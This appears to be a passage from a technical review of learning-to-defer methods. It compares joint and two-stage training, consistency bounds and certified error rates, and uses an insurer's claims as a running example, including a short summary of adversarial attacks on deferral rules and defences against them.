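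Systems with nearly equal accuracy distributed their mistakes very differently across dialects. The network alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. With a moderator who was equally accurate on both groups of tweets, and whose own difference was only 3 points, the difference rose to 29 points in the joint system and 45 in the two-stage system. With a moderator who was less accurate on other tweets, it was 23 points in the joint system and 15 in the two-stage system. Neither design was reliably fairer, and an insurer cannot infer a system's fairness from the fairness of its parts.

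Okati and colleagues used the same tweets, with real people's answers, and 10,000 galaxy photographs. They limited the share of cases that people could handle and compared their joint algorithm with Mozannar and Sontag's joint loss, two confidence-based methods, and a model working alone. Their algorithm had the lowest test error on both datasets, with limits of 80% on the tweets and 60% on the galaxies. They present the results as curves, without the exact differences.

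The moderators may explain the contrast between the two studies. A simulated moderator with one accuracy per dialect gives the network little to adapt to, whereas real people find particular tweets hard. However, Okati and colleagues treated the most common human label as correct. Each tweet had only three to five labels, so each person's own vote helped decide the answer they were judged against. If two of three people call a tweet offensive, a label drawn at random from the three counts as correct two times in three, whatever the tweet contains. An insurer that graded its clerks by majority vote would overestimate their accuracy in the same way.

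### A larger network narrows the gap

Charusaie and colleagues tested the argument that joint training helps mainly when a model lacks capacity. They used CIFAR-10 and a simulated expert who classified five categories perfectly and guessed on the others. Their classifier had two convolutional layers followed by two ordinary layers. They gradually widened these layers while keeping the deferral network the same size. The advantage of joint training shrank as the classifier grew.

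This result agrees with their theorem, but they call the number of parameters only a rough proxy for the capacity in the theorem. The experiment covers only one dataset, one type of expert and networks that were small even in 2022. It therefore supports the direction of the effect but does not show how large a model has to be before the gap becomes negligible.

### When few cases have expert decisions

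In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Charusaie and colleagues provided the correct answer for every picture but an expert decision for only some. Averaged over ten trials, the two-stage system was the more accurate one when most pictures had no expert decision, which is consistent with the bound described earlier.

The researchers then let the joint network learn the categories from all the pictures before training it to defer using the smaller set. This narrowed the gap, but the network still did worse than the two-stage system when expert decisions were very scarce.

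Mozannar and Sontag tried nearly the same remedy on CIFAR10H, where only 5,000 of 55,000 training pictures had human answers, and it worked. Their network first learned from the 50,000 pictures without human answers, then used the other 5,000 to learn when to defer. It reached 96.03% accuracy, compared with 95.09% for the two-stage system and 96.29% for the method that filled in the missing answers. The two studies used different networks and experts. People were about 91% to 98% accurate on every category in CIFAR10H, whereas the simulated expert in the other study was perfect on half of the categories and almost useless on the rest. An insurer with few clerk decisions cannot tell from these results which design will work better.

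But it may be able to choose which claims the clerks decide. Charusaie and colleagues tested their method for doing this on artificial data, with cases scattered between 0 and 1. The human was right on cases below 0.3, where the model could only guess, and wrong on cases above 0.3, where the answers were easy to learn. On average over 1,000 repetitions, the method reached a similar error with fewer human decisions than joint or two-stage training on randomly chosen cases. The data met all the assumptions of their theory, but real clerks would not.

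### Why a fixed price can favour two stages

The label smoothing that Narasimhan and colleagues found in the usual joint losses (see the previous section) gets worse as the deferral cost rises.

Suppose there are *K* possible answers, the correct answer is certain, and the expert is always wrong on cases of this kind. The model should learn to give the correct answer. With a price of *c*, the ideal shares under the joint softmax loss are

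$$p_{\text{correct}}=\frac{1+c}{1+Kc},\qquad p_{\text{each wrong answer}}=\frac{c}{1+Kc}$$

With 100 classes and a price of 0.5, the target probability is 1.5/51 (2.9%) for the correct answer and 0.5/51 (1.0%) for each of the 99 wrong answers. With an ordinary loss, the targets would be 100% and 0%. The table shows how the target flattens as the number of classes grows.

| Number of classes | Price 0.05: correct | Price 0.05: each wrong | Price 0.5: correct | Price 0.5: each wrong |
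|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.5% | 4.5% | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 70.0% | 3.3% | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 17.5% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

At a deferral cost of 0.5, the ideal probability of the correct class is three times that of each wrong class, regardless of the number of classes. But each additional class is another that the network could mistake for the correct one. An insurer that assigns each claim one of 1,000 damage codes would probably notice the loss of accuracy even at a deferral cost of 0.05.

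Narasimhan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on CIFAR-100, with a very small network deferring to a larger one. As they raised the penalty for deferring from 0 towards 1, the small network became less accurate, even on its training images. Its output probabilities also spread more evenly over the classes, as the formula predicts.

They note, crediting Mozannar, that they simplified the loss by using the same upper limit on costs for every case, whereas Mozannar and Sontag's original loss adjusts the limit to each case. The original loss therefore doesn't flatten the probabilities on cases the expert gets right, but it still underfits where the expert is wrong. If the expert is right on nine out of ten similar images, with 100 classes and a deferral cost of 0.5, the ideal probability for the correct answer is 16.3% under the original loss and 2.9% under the simplified one, while each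 wrong answer gets a little under 1% in both. The two losses coincide when the expert is always wrong, which is when the model most needs to be right.

Narasimhan and colleagues then compared the joint losses with their two post-hoc methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The experts were larger networks trained on only some of the categories, such as the dogs in ImageNet. The post-hoc methods were more accurate at most deferral rates, particularly when the penalty for deferring was high and the systems deferred few images. At high penalties, the jointly trained systems did significantly worse than the small network trained normally and used alone.

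The comparison with the small network is the most relevant one for an organisation with a frozen model, because both post-hoc methods used the expert's decisions in training. For one of them, the researchers trained the small network jointly at a price of zero and added the price afterwards. Its success shows that developers should leave the price out of joint training, but not that an ordinary frozen model beats a well-trained joint one.

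When the larger network had been trained on all the categories, a plain confidence threshold was much more competitive. The post-hoc methods matched or slightly beat it, and both did much better than the joint losses when the system could make few calls to the larger network. An organisation that routes queries from a small general model to a large one is in a similar position, so a joint loss that includes a penalty for each call could work worse for it than a simple threshold.

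### What rules achieved on fixed medical models

Two medical studies tested a deferral rule on a fixed model but did not compare it with a jointly trained system. They can show how much the rule improves on the model alone, but not how much accuracy is lost by freezing the model.

In the study of retinal photographs described earlier, Raghu and colleagues reduced the error from the network's 4% to roughly 3.5% by dividing the work between the network and doctors, partly through extra opinions from doctors. They also ranked the photographs to find those the network could safely handle alone. When they ranked by the network's own uncertainty, the network made no mistakes on the safest 35% of the photographs. Ranking by the predicted difference between the doctors' and the network's errors raised that to 44%. A hospital that considers a machine's mistake ten times worse than a doctor's could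 therefore still automate a large part of the work, though finding no mistakes in one small test set does not prove that the error rate is zero.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested two-stage deferral on 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without help from an AI tool. The tool, which stayed fixed, was right on 92.0% of judgments about 14 conditions. The radiologists were right on 91.9% without the tool and 92.3% with it. A standard two-stage rule, which chose between the tool and an unaided radiologist, was right on 92.0%, no better than the tool alone.

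Sun and colleagues then added the option of deferring to a radiologist who could see the tool's output. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases deferred. Simple networks that predicted whether each reader would be right beat a formal deferral loss, which reached at most 94.4%. One of the best rules used only the name of the condition, in effect assigning each of the 14 conditions to the tool, the radiologist or the radiologist with the tool.

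The size of this improvement calls for caution. Sun and colleagues suggest that the standard rule failed because it overfitted the small dataset, which is an odd explanation because a rule with three options learned well from the same data. They also had to pool the radiologists into a single artificial reader, because different groups had read different images. Pooling can hide individual mistakes, and a real patient's X-ray usually goes to one radiologist.

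The researchers repeated the test on two larger X-ray collections, with real readings by unaided radiologists but simulated answers for the tool and for radiologists using it. There the standard rule did help, reaching 95.0% accuracy on CheXpert, where the best single reader reached 91.0%, and 95.3% on VinDr-CXR, where the best reader reached 94.0%. Adding the third option raised these figures to 98.8% and 96.9%. Since they chose the simulated error rates for each condition, a rule that uses the condition has a built-in advantage.

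Sun and colleagues describe their work as the first evaluation of learning to defer on real medical images with human readings. Raghu and colleagues had already tested a fixed network and a rule for dividing cases, using photographs graded by doctors, although they called the problem triage.

### From small classifiers to foundation models

None of these experiments compares joint and two-stage deferral on a large pretrained model. The CheXpert test by Mozannar and Sontag comes closest, because its network was pretrained on ImageNet. But the researchers then trained both versions on X-rays, so the gap of a few hundredths in AUROC measures the effect of replacing one ordinary training pass with a joint one. A hospital that cannot change the weights would also miss the three ordinary passes that both versions shared, which could easily have a larger effect.

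Applying the measured gaps to foundation models is therefore an inference, and there are reasons to expect both smaller and larger gaps. The trend Charusaie and colleagues observed suggests that a much larger model has less to gain from neglecting some cases. However, their classifiers were tested on the task they had learned, while a foundation model may never have seen an insurer's claims. Most of the experts were also simulated, with sharply defined areas of knowledge, which makes adapting to them unusually rewarding. A clerk's strengths are harder to learn, both for a joint system and for a post-hoc rule.

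A direct test would start from one pretrained model and build three systems: one with frozen weights, one fine-tuned in the ordinary way and one trained jointly with its deferral rule. All three would need the same expert records and a well-fitted rule, and they would have to be compared at several deferral rates. If the frozen and joint systems differ in accuracy by one percentage point, and only one of them is right on 5% of cases, detecting the difference with the usual 80% power takes about 3,900 test cases. An insurer with 324 test claims could not tell such a gap from chance.

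## Which guarantees survive?

Two kinds of guarantee survive when the model is frozen. A consistency guarantee means that as an insurer collects more records, its deferral rule approaches the best rule for its existing model, which may be worse than the best combination of model and rule. A certified error rate limits how often the model makes mistakes in future cases. The insurer calculates it from a calibration set (labelled cases kept out of training) and needs no access to the weights. Even a poor model can meet such a limit if the rule defers almost every case.

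### Bounds for a fixed model

Consistency concerns unlimited data, so it gives no figure for any real archive of claims. In their paper on abstention, Mao and colleagues prove a more precise result, which links a rule's distance from its training optimum to the system's distance from the best achievable loss. They begin by fixing a model *h*, which can be any classifier. Write *L_h(r)* for the system's loss when rule *r* works with this model, and *S_h(r)* for the surrogate loss that the developer minimises to learn the rule. A star marks the lowest value that any available rule can reach. The bound is

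$$L_h(r)-L_h^*+M_L\ \le\ \Gamma\!\left(\frac{S_h(r)-S_h^*+M_S}{c}\right)$$

where *c* is the price of abstaining and Γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. *M_L* and *M_S* are zero if the available rules are flexible enough. Training that brings the surrogate loss down to its minimum then also brings the system's loss down to *L_h\**.

That target is specific to one model. In the insurance example, it is 0.109 for the ordinary model, while the jointly trained system reached 0.094. Extra claims will bring a rule on the ordinary model closer to 0.109 but never below it.

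For the logistic version of direct training, a short calculation shows that the learned rule's deferral loss exceeds the best rule's by at most √(2*wS*). Here *S* is the amount by which the rule's average training loss exceeds its lowest possible value, and *w* is the sum of the model's average error, the clerk's average error and the price. The insurer's *w* is 0.134 + 0.0875 + 0.05, or about 0.27, so if *S* is 0.001, the extra deferral loss is at most 0.023. Halving that limit requires cutting *S* to a quarter.

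The published bound is much looser because it divides by the abstention penalty. At a penalty of 0.05, the same training excess gives a limit of 0.2, compared with 0.019 from the direct calculation. Mao's thesis gives a version for several experts, which divides by the lowest possible value of one minus the expert's penalty. If an expert's mistake carries the full penalty of 1, that value is zero, and the bound as stated is infinite for the logistic loss. These theorems establish that a method converges, but an insurer can't use them to estimate its own losses.

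*M_L* and *M_S* are minimizability gaps, which matter when the available rules are too simple. Suppose the insurer allows only thresholds on the model's confidence. For any single claim, some threshold makes the right decision, but no single threshold does so for all three types of claim. The best single threshold has a deferral loss of 0.1135, compared with 0.109 if the insurer could choose a threshold separately for each claim, so *M_L* is 0.0045. A richer family of rules reduces this gap, but more records do not.

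### The model's own errors stay in the bound

Narasimhan and colleagues prove one bound for each of their two post-hoc methods, relative to the best system that anyone could build with any model and any rule.

Their Theorem 2 covers threshold correction. With π again for the estimated probability of each answer, ε for the expert's estimated chance of error and *c* for the price, it is

$$L_{\text{plug-in}}-L_{\text{best}}\ \le\ (1+c)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y\big|P(y\mid x)-\pi_y(x)\big|\Big]+2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|e_{\text{expert}}(x)-\varepsilon(x)\big|\Big]$$

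The sum over answers measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The other part measures the error in the insurer's estimate of the clerk's mistakes, and it shrinks as the clerk decides more claims. If the insurer takes π straight from a frozen model, the sum over answers cannot shrink in the same way.

For example, the overconfident model from the earlier section assigned 95% confidence to type B claims but was right on only 80% of them. With two possible answers, its probabilities on these claims are off by 0.15 for each answer, or 0.30 in total. Type B claims make up a quarter of all claims, so with a deferral penalty of 0.05, the bound allows an extra loss of 1.05 × 0.30 × 0.25, or about 0.079. The actual extra loss is 0.025, because the rule keeps type B claims that it should defer, which adds 0.10 to the loss on each.

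Recalibrating the scores on held-out claims would remove this error, but it can't separate claims that have the same score. Suppose the model reports a 70% chance of validity for two equally common kinds of claim, and the true chances are 90% and 50%. The scores are right on average, so recalibration doesn't change them. If the clerk errs on 15% of both kinds, the plug-in rule compares an expected loss of 0.30 for keeping a claim with 0.20 for deferring it, and defers everything. The model alone would have erred on only 10% of the claims that are usually valid, so the insurer loses an extra 0.10 on average for each of those. A directly trained rule that takes the claim as input can learn to leave these claims to the model, which stays unchanged.

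Narasimhan and colleagues' Theorem 4 covers direct training. Write *E(h)* for a model's error rate over all cases, *ĥ* for the model in use and *r̂* for the rule learned for it. Then

$$L(\hat h,\hat r)-L_{\text{best}}\ \le\ \Psi\Big(S_{\hat h}(\hat r)-\min_r S_{\hat h}(r)\Big)+\Big(E(\hat h)-\min_h E(h)\Big)$$

Ψ is an increasing function with Ψ(0) = 0. Its input is the rule's excess training loss for this model, which falls as the insurer collects deferral records if the rule is flexible enough. The last bracket is the model's excess error compared with the best possible classifier. It doesn't contain the rule, so more deferral data doesn't affect it.

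The off-the-shelf model from the earlier example had errors of 7%, 25% and 42% on the three types of claim. If no classifier could do better than 4%, 20% and 40%, the model's excess error is 3.35 percentage points. If the rule's part of the bound were 0.02 with 1,000 records and shrank in proportion to 1/√*n*, it would be 0.002 with 100,000 records, while the model's part would still be 0.0335.

The theorem somewhat overstates the loss from freezing the model, because it counts the model's excess error on every claim, including those that the clerks decide. With type B deferred, only the 2.1 points of excess error on types A and C matter. The best rule for the frozen model has a deferral loss of 0.130, which is 0.021 above the ideal system's 0.109. In general, freezing adds at most the model's excess error on the cases that the ideal system would keep. A hospital or insurer can therefore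 worry less about a model's weakness on cases that an expert will take anyway.

Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods depend on a reliable base classifier, that the final system inherits the classifier's weaknesses, and that errors in learning the deferral rule may compound those weaknesses.

Mao and colleagues' Theorem 6 bounds a whole two-stage system against the best pair in the available families of models and rules. The bound includes a minimizability gap for the model, which can stay large even after perfect training. This gap is large in the earlier example of the four kinds of claim, because a straight line can get any one kind right but not all four. The theorem is therefore consistent with that example, where freezing the best straight line lost 24 percentage points.

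Two-stage design has one theoretical advantage, which is that the model can train on the ordinary logistic loss. Mao and colleagues prove that, when the model and a separate rejection function are trained together, many natural surrogate losses cannot have a useful bound of this kind. Some losses that do have one, such as the mean absolute error, are hard to optimise. Mao and colleagues compared the methods on three image collections, with abstention instead of deferral to an expert, and averaged the abstention loss over three runs.

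| Dataset | Joint, Mozannar and Sontag's loss | Joint, mean absolute error | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.61% | 2.22% | 0.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.48% | 3.64% | 3.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.40% | 14.99% | 9.23% |

The two-stage method did best on all three, so the practical difficulty of minimising the joint training loss can outweigh joint training's theoretical advantage. These results do not show which method is better for deferral, because in these experiments the penalty for abstaining is the same for every case and there is no expert for the model to adapt to.

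### When a perfect pair exists

Realizable consistency is the property that matters for limited models. A surrogate loss has it if, whenever some available pair of model and rule has zero deferral loss, minimising the surrogate is guaranteed to bring the deferral loss to zero in the limit.

A two-stage design can miss the perfect pair of model and deferral rule. For example, suppose an insurer's model can only approve all claims on one side of a single size cut-off and refuse the rest. Deferring carries no penalty. Small and large claims are always valid, and medium ones never are.

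| | Small (45% of claims) | Medium (30%) | Large (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Clerk | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Best model on its own | Approve (right) | Refuse (right) | Refuse (wrong) |
| Model in the perfect pair | Refuse (wrong) | Refuse (right) | Approve (right) |

Ordinary training finds the cut-off between small and medium claims, which is wrong on 25% of claims but better than every other choice. Once the insurer freezes this model, no deferral rule can lower that error, even with a million records, because the clerk also gets the large claims wrong.

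The perfect pair puts the cut-off between medium and large claims and sends small claims to the clerk. On its own, the pair's model would be wrong on 45% of claims, so a developer who trained and tested only the model would never choose that model.

Joint training with the usual losses may not find this pair either, because those losses lack realizable consistency. Mao credits Mozannar, Lang and colleagues with proving this. In 2023 they also proposed a joint loss that is realizably consistent, provided that multiplying the scores of any available model or rule by a constant gives another available model or rule. They could not establish whether their loss was consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao and colleagues then found joint losses for abstention that are consistent in both senses.

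Mao also proves realizable consistency for two-stage losses, but only when an expert's cost is constant. If every deferral has the same positive cost, a system can reach zero loss only by never deferring, so the model must be perfect alone. Ordinary training already finds such a model. The theorem therefore does not cover the insurer's small case, where the expert's mistakes vary and the model and expert are perfect only together.

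With a deferral penalty of 0.05, the small case no longer fits the definition, because the best pair has a loss of 0.0225 instead of zero. That is still far below the frozen model's 0.25. Real archives almost never allow a perfect pair, since clerks disagree and files lack facts, so realizable consistency is mainly useful for detecting losses that waste a limited model's capacity.

### Certifying an error rate on new cases

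An insurer also wants to know how often the model will be wrong on the claims it keeps next month, and consistency does not provide that error rate. The usual approach comes from selective classification, in which a model answers some cases, declines the rest and is judged by its error rate on the answered ones. Mao and colleagues object that selective classification does not suit deferral when there are several experts or when the cost depends on the correct answer. This objection is fair when selective classification is used as a training objective, but it matters less for checking a finished system, because the insurer can choose how to count mistakes.

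Suppose that the insurer has already fixed its model, rule and threshold. It runs them on settled claims that played no part in building them. The model keeps 300 of these and gets none wrong. Its true error rate on kept claims could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which such a good result would have a probability of exactly 5%. For *n* kept claims with *k* mistakes, it is the value of *p* that solves

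$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

| Kept claims checked | Mistakes | Observed error | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 50 | 1.7% | 2.1% |

The 95% describes the procedure. If many insurers calculated limits this way, at most about one in twenty would get a limit below its true error rate, and no insurer could tell whether its own limit was too low. The calculation assumes that the checked and future claims are independent draws from the same mix.

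The calculation uses only the model's answers, the rule's decisions and the correct answers, so it is the same for any source of answers, including a model on a provider's computers or a spreadsheet formula. The limit remains valid even if the confidence score that decides which claims the model keeps is unreliable, but a bad score makes it harder to find a large group of claims with few mistakes.

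### Trying several thresholds

The limit is no longer valid if the insurer tries 20 thresholds on the same claims and reports the one that looks best. Each of the 20 limits has a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can be much higher, and choosing the best-looking result favours lucky ones. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of thresholds, which leaves 0.25% for each. The limit on the error rate then rises from 1.0% to 2.0% if there are no mistakes in 300 kept claims, and from 3.5% to 5.0% if there are five.

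Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, reduced this penalty with a binary search. Their algorithm tests a threshold in the middle of the ranked cases, then moves up or down depending on whether the limit is met. It needs about 13 tests for 5,000 cases, so it divides the permitted chance of failure by 13. On ImageNet, it guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of the test pictures, counting an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's first five guesses.

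*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice as a series of statistical tests. For each threshold, the insurer assumes that the error rate exceeds its limit, and certifies the threshold only if the data would be very unlikely under that assumption. In one version, the insurer avoids dividing the 5% by listing the thresholds from most to least cautious before looking at the calibration data, testing them in that order and stopping at the first failure.

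Here is an invented example with 1,000 calibration claims and a limit of 2% for errors on kept claims.

| Keep claims with confidence above | Kept | Mistakes | Chance of so few mistakes at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 0.97 | 400 | 2 | 0.013 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 5 | 0.019 |
| 0.90 | 800 | 11 | 0.12 |

Testing in order, the insurer can certify the thresholds of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, because each chance is below 0.05. It stops at 0.90, where the observed error was 1.4%, below the 2% limit, but 800 claims are too few to rule out a true rate of 2%. It therefore uses 0.95, which leaves 60% of claims with the model. If the insurer instead divided 5% by four, each chance would have to be below 0.0125, and no threshold would pass.

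Ordered testing can also stop before it reaches the useful thresholds if the most cautious threshold keeps too few claims. If it keeps only 50, a true error rate of 2% would still produce no mistakes 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), so even a perfect result fails the test. The insurer should therefore start with a threshold that keeps at least 149 calibration claims, the smallest number that can pass with no mistakes.

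### Average guarantees and the clerk's mistakes

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022), by several of the researchers behind *Learn then Test*, offers a simpler but weaker promise. The average loss on a new case, over repeated draws of the calibration set and the new case, is at most the chosen limit α. If the loss on one case is 1 when the model keeps it and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise, the insurer picks the least cautious threshold for which

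$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where *k* is the number of kept mistakes among all *n* calibration claims. With 1,000 claims and a limit of 2%, up to 19 mistakes are allowed, so the threshold of 0.90 with its 11 mistakes passes.

The earlier method limits the share of mistakes among kept claims, with 95% confidence that the limit holds for the particular threshold chosen. This one limits kept mistakes as a share of all claims, and only on average, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold whose rate exceeds the limit. An insurer that will calibrate once and run the system for a year probably wants the 95% guarantee.

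Conformal risk control also requires that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss on any case. The model's mistakes on the claims it keeps meet this condition, because deferring a claim can only remove one of them. The combined mistakes of model and clerks do not, because deferring a claim adds a mistake when the model is right and the clerk is wrong. *Learn then Test* does not need the condition, so the insurer can use it to certify the combined error. To do so, the insurer needs a clerk's decision on every calibration claim that any candidate threshold would defer.

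This stricter test can show that no threshold is good enough. In the three-type example, the clerks get 8.75% of claims wrong if they decide everything, and no deferral rule based on the type of claim does better. No such rule can meet a 5% limit on the system's error, so the test will most likely certify nothing. A 5% limit on the error on kept claims is easy to meet, because the model could keep only routine dents. An insurer that advertises the certified figure should state which claims the figure covers.

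Researchers now use both methods with language models. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets a threshold on a model's uncertainty so that the error rate among the answers it gives stays below a chosen level, using binomial limits like those above. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses conformal risk control to decide when a main model should hand a question to a more cautious model or a person. It works through an API and changes no weights. Both still require correct answers to the calibration questions, which are expensive to get for long, open-ended text. A wrong label in the calibration set also makes the limit wrong.

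### A valid limit on a poor system

A certified error rate is meaningful only alongside the deferral rate, because a poor model can meet the same limit as a good one by deferring more cases. Suppose that two insurers each test 3,000 claims and want to certify an error of at most 2%. The first has a good model that keeps 1,800 claims and gets 25 wrong, for an upper limit of 1.9%. The second has a poor model, so it raises the threshold until the model keeps only 150 claims, all correct, for an upper limit of just under 2%. Both get the same certificate, but clerks decide 40% of claims at the first insurer and 95% at the second.

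The guarantee also applies only to the average over kept claims. In the example of 600 kept claims with five mistakes, all five might be on motorcycle claims. If only 30 of the kept claims were for motorcycles, the model would be wrong on one in six of them even though its overall error rate met the limit. An insurer that needs a limit for each type of vehicle has to count claims and mistakes separately for each type, have enough claims of each, and correct for the number of types.

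### When the cases or the model change

All these limits assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Suppose that 90% of kept claims are routine, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are complicated, with an error rate of 8%. The overall error rate is 1.7%. If a storm raises the share of complicated claims among those kept to 40%, the overall error rate rises to 3.8%, although the model and threshold are the same. If the insurer knows how the mix has changed, it can give the complicated calibration claims more weight. If the calibration set had no complicated claims of this kind, the insurer needs new labelled claims.

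It can detect such a change by sending a random sample of kept claims to clerks, whatever the rule decides. At an error of 3.8%, the chance of finding no mistakes among 150 sampled claims is 0.3%. Certifying that the error is still below 2% takes a much larger sample. If the true error is 1.7%, the sample needs almost 13,000 claims for an 80% chance of success. Monitoring is expensive when a system runs close to its limit, so a wider margin at the start can save more money than it costs.

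A provider can also replace the model behind an interface without notice, and the old calibration results then describe a model no longer in use. A new model may be better overall and still exceed the limit, for example if its confidence scores are higher and more claims are therefore kept at the same threshold. Where the provider offers fixed versions, the insurer should use one. Otherwise it can store its calibration claims with their correct answers and run them through the model at regular intervals, which requires no new labels. Repeated tests need a correction, so with twelve monthly tests and a combined 5% chance of error, certifying 2% with no mistakes takes 272 kept claims each time instead of the 149 needed for a single test.

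If the clerks change, a certificate that limits the model's mistakes on the claims it keeps stays valid, because the clerks don't decide those claims. A certificate for the whole system can fail, and the deferral rule may no longer be a good one. In the three-type example, deferring type B is worthwhile while the clerk's error on it is below 15%. If experienced staff leave and the error rises from 5% to 18%, the old rule will keep sending the clerks claims that the model would handle at lower cost. The problem wouldn't show in the model's scores, so the insurer has to keep checking deferred claims against their final outcomes to notice it.

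### Attacks on the deferral rule

The claims used for calibration are ordinary ones, but a dishonest claimant can choose what to submit. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on the deferral rule itself, in which the attacker makes a small change to the input so that the case goes to the wrong decision-maker. An untargeted attack aims for any bad allocation, while a targeted attack sends the case to a chosen expert, perhaps one who is known to be weak, or one who is paid per case and shares the profits with the attacker. The researchers held the model's and experts' answers constant, so all the damage came from the allocation.

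The experiments tested a standard two-stage rule and a hardened version on three tasks. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, three simulated experts could each identify some of the categories, and one of them could identify only a few.

| Task and measure | Rule | No attack | Untargeted attack | Steered to the weakest expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy (higher is better) | Standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
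| | Hardened | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |
| House prices, typical error (lower is better) | Standard | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| | Hardened | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

In the third task, finding objects in photographs, an untargeted attack reduced the standard system's score from 44.4 to 9.7 and the hardened system's from 43.9 to 39.0. Without an attack, the defence lowered accuracy by almost six points on CIFAR-100 and by very little on the other tasks.

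The hardened rule is trained with an extra penalty. For each case, the penalty grows with how much a small change to the input can alter the differences between the rule's scores for the model and the experts. The developer uses cross-validation to tune two settings that balance ordinary accuracy against resistance to attack. Training doesn't change the weights of the model or the experts, so an insurer with a frozen model can use the method.

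Montreuil and colleagues also prove a consistency bound for a closely related training loss, evaluated under the worst small change an attacker could make. Like Narasimhan and colleagues' Theorem 4, the bound has one term for the rule's excess training loss and another for the fixed model's excess error. Hardening the rule against attacks therefore does not remove the penalty for a weak model.

The experiments probably overstate both the danger and the protection. The researchers calculated the attacks using the correct answers and the system's costs, which a claimant would rarely have. They tested the defence only against the kinds of attack they had designed, and limited those to small changes in the input, so the tests don't cover larger changes such as a staged photograph of a dent.

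The model's own answers are another weakness. Montreuil and colleagues leave them out because a developer can strengthen each model separately before deployment, but an insurer with a frozen model cannot. The insurer can instead send a random 2% of all claims to a clerk regardless of the rule, which is a check an attacker can't steer. If a fraudster submits 50 manipulated claims, there is then a 64% chance that a clerk sees at least one.

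## What can be done with a language model behind an API?

An insurer that reaches a language model through an API can use most of the rules described so far, because those rules need only the model's answers, a measure of how doubtful each answer is, and records of past cases. The measure of doubt is the hardest of these to get. An image classifier gives every category a probability, but a language model returns text, and the provider decides what else to include.

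### Four levels of access

Researchers usually distinguish three levels of access to a model. Black-box access returns only text, grey-box access adds some internal signals, and white-box access exposes the whole model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts its methods by these levels. For deferral, it helps to add a fourth level, a fine-tuning service, where the provider trains a copy of its model on the customer's examples.

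| Access | What the insurer gets | What it can build |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The answers | A threshold on stated confidence or on agreement between repeated answers; a separate classifier; a fitted rule that uses all of these as inputs |
| Token probabilities | Also the probability of each piece of text | Also a threshold on the model's own probabilities; a plug-in rule, after checking those probabilities |
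| Fine-tuning service | A copy of the model trained on its examples | Also a model that declines some cases or marks its doubtful answers |
| Full weights | Everything | Also joint training with any loss |

These levels of access don't always include one another, since a provider can offer fine-tuning and still return only text. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) notes that many APIs withhold token probabilities. An organisation with the weights can also read the model's internal activations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a rule using these activations matched a stronger model's 91.2% accuracy on mathematics problems at 17% lower cost.

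### Measuring doubt

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each. If the insurer asks for a one-word decision, the probability of "approve" can serve as the confidence score without extra computation. A longer answer requires combining many probabilities, and the same 2025 paper lists several ways to do this, including one minus the product of all the probabilities, and the average or the maximum of their negative logarithms.

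How token probabilities are combined into one score matters for long answers. Suppose the model writes a 100-token letter to a claimant and gives every token a probability of 99%. The product is only 0.37, even though the model is confident in each token. If the token for the repair cost instead has a probability of 50%, the average negative logarithm rises only from 0.010 to 0.017, while the maximum negative logarithm rises from 0.01 to 0.69. An insurer that cares mainly about the repair cost should use the probability of that figure alone.

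*Language Model Cascades* (2024) used quantiles of the token uncertainties and fitted a small rule to several of them. The fitted rule performed most consistently, although unfitted rules were generally about as good. Adding the small model's embedding, a list of numbers that the model computes from the text, improved the results slightly. Adding intermediate embeddings from the large model improved them a lot, but only an organisation that runs the large model can get those. On this evidence, a customer with token probabilities but no weights loses little.

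If the API returns only text, the insurer can ask the same question ten times and count how often each answer appears. If seven answers are "approve", the estimated probability is 0.7. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) found that such frequencies were a workable substitute for token probabilities in telling right answers from wrong ones. But with ten answers and a true probability of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14, so the insurer cannot reliably distinguish 0.7 from 0.8. It also has to pay for ten answers instead of one. Agreement among the answers doesn't help if the model has learned something false, because it will consistently repeat the mistake.

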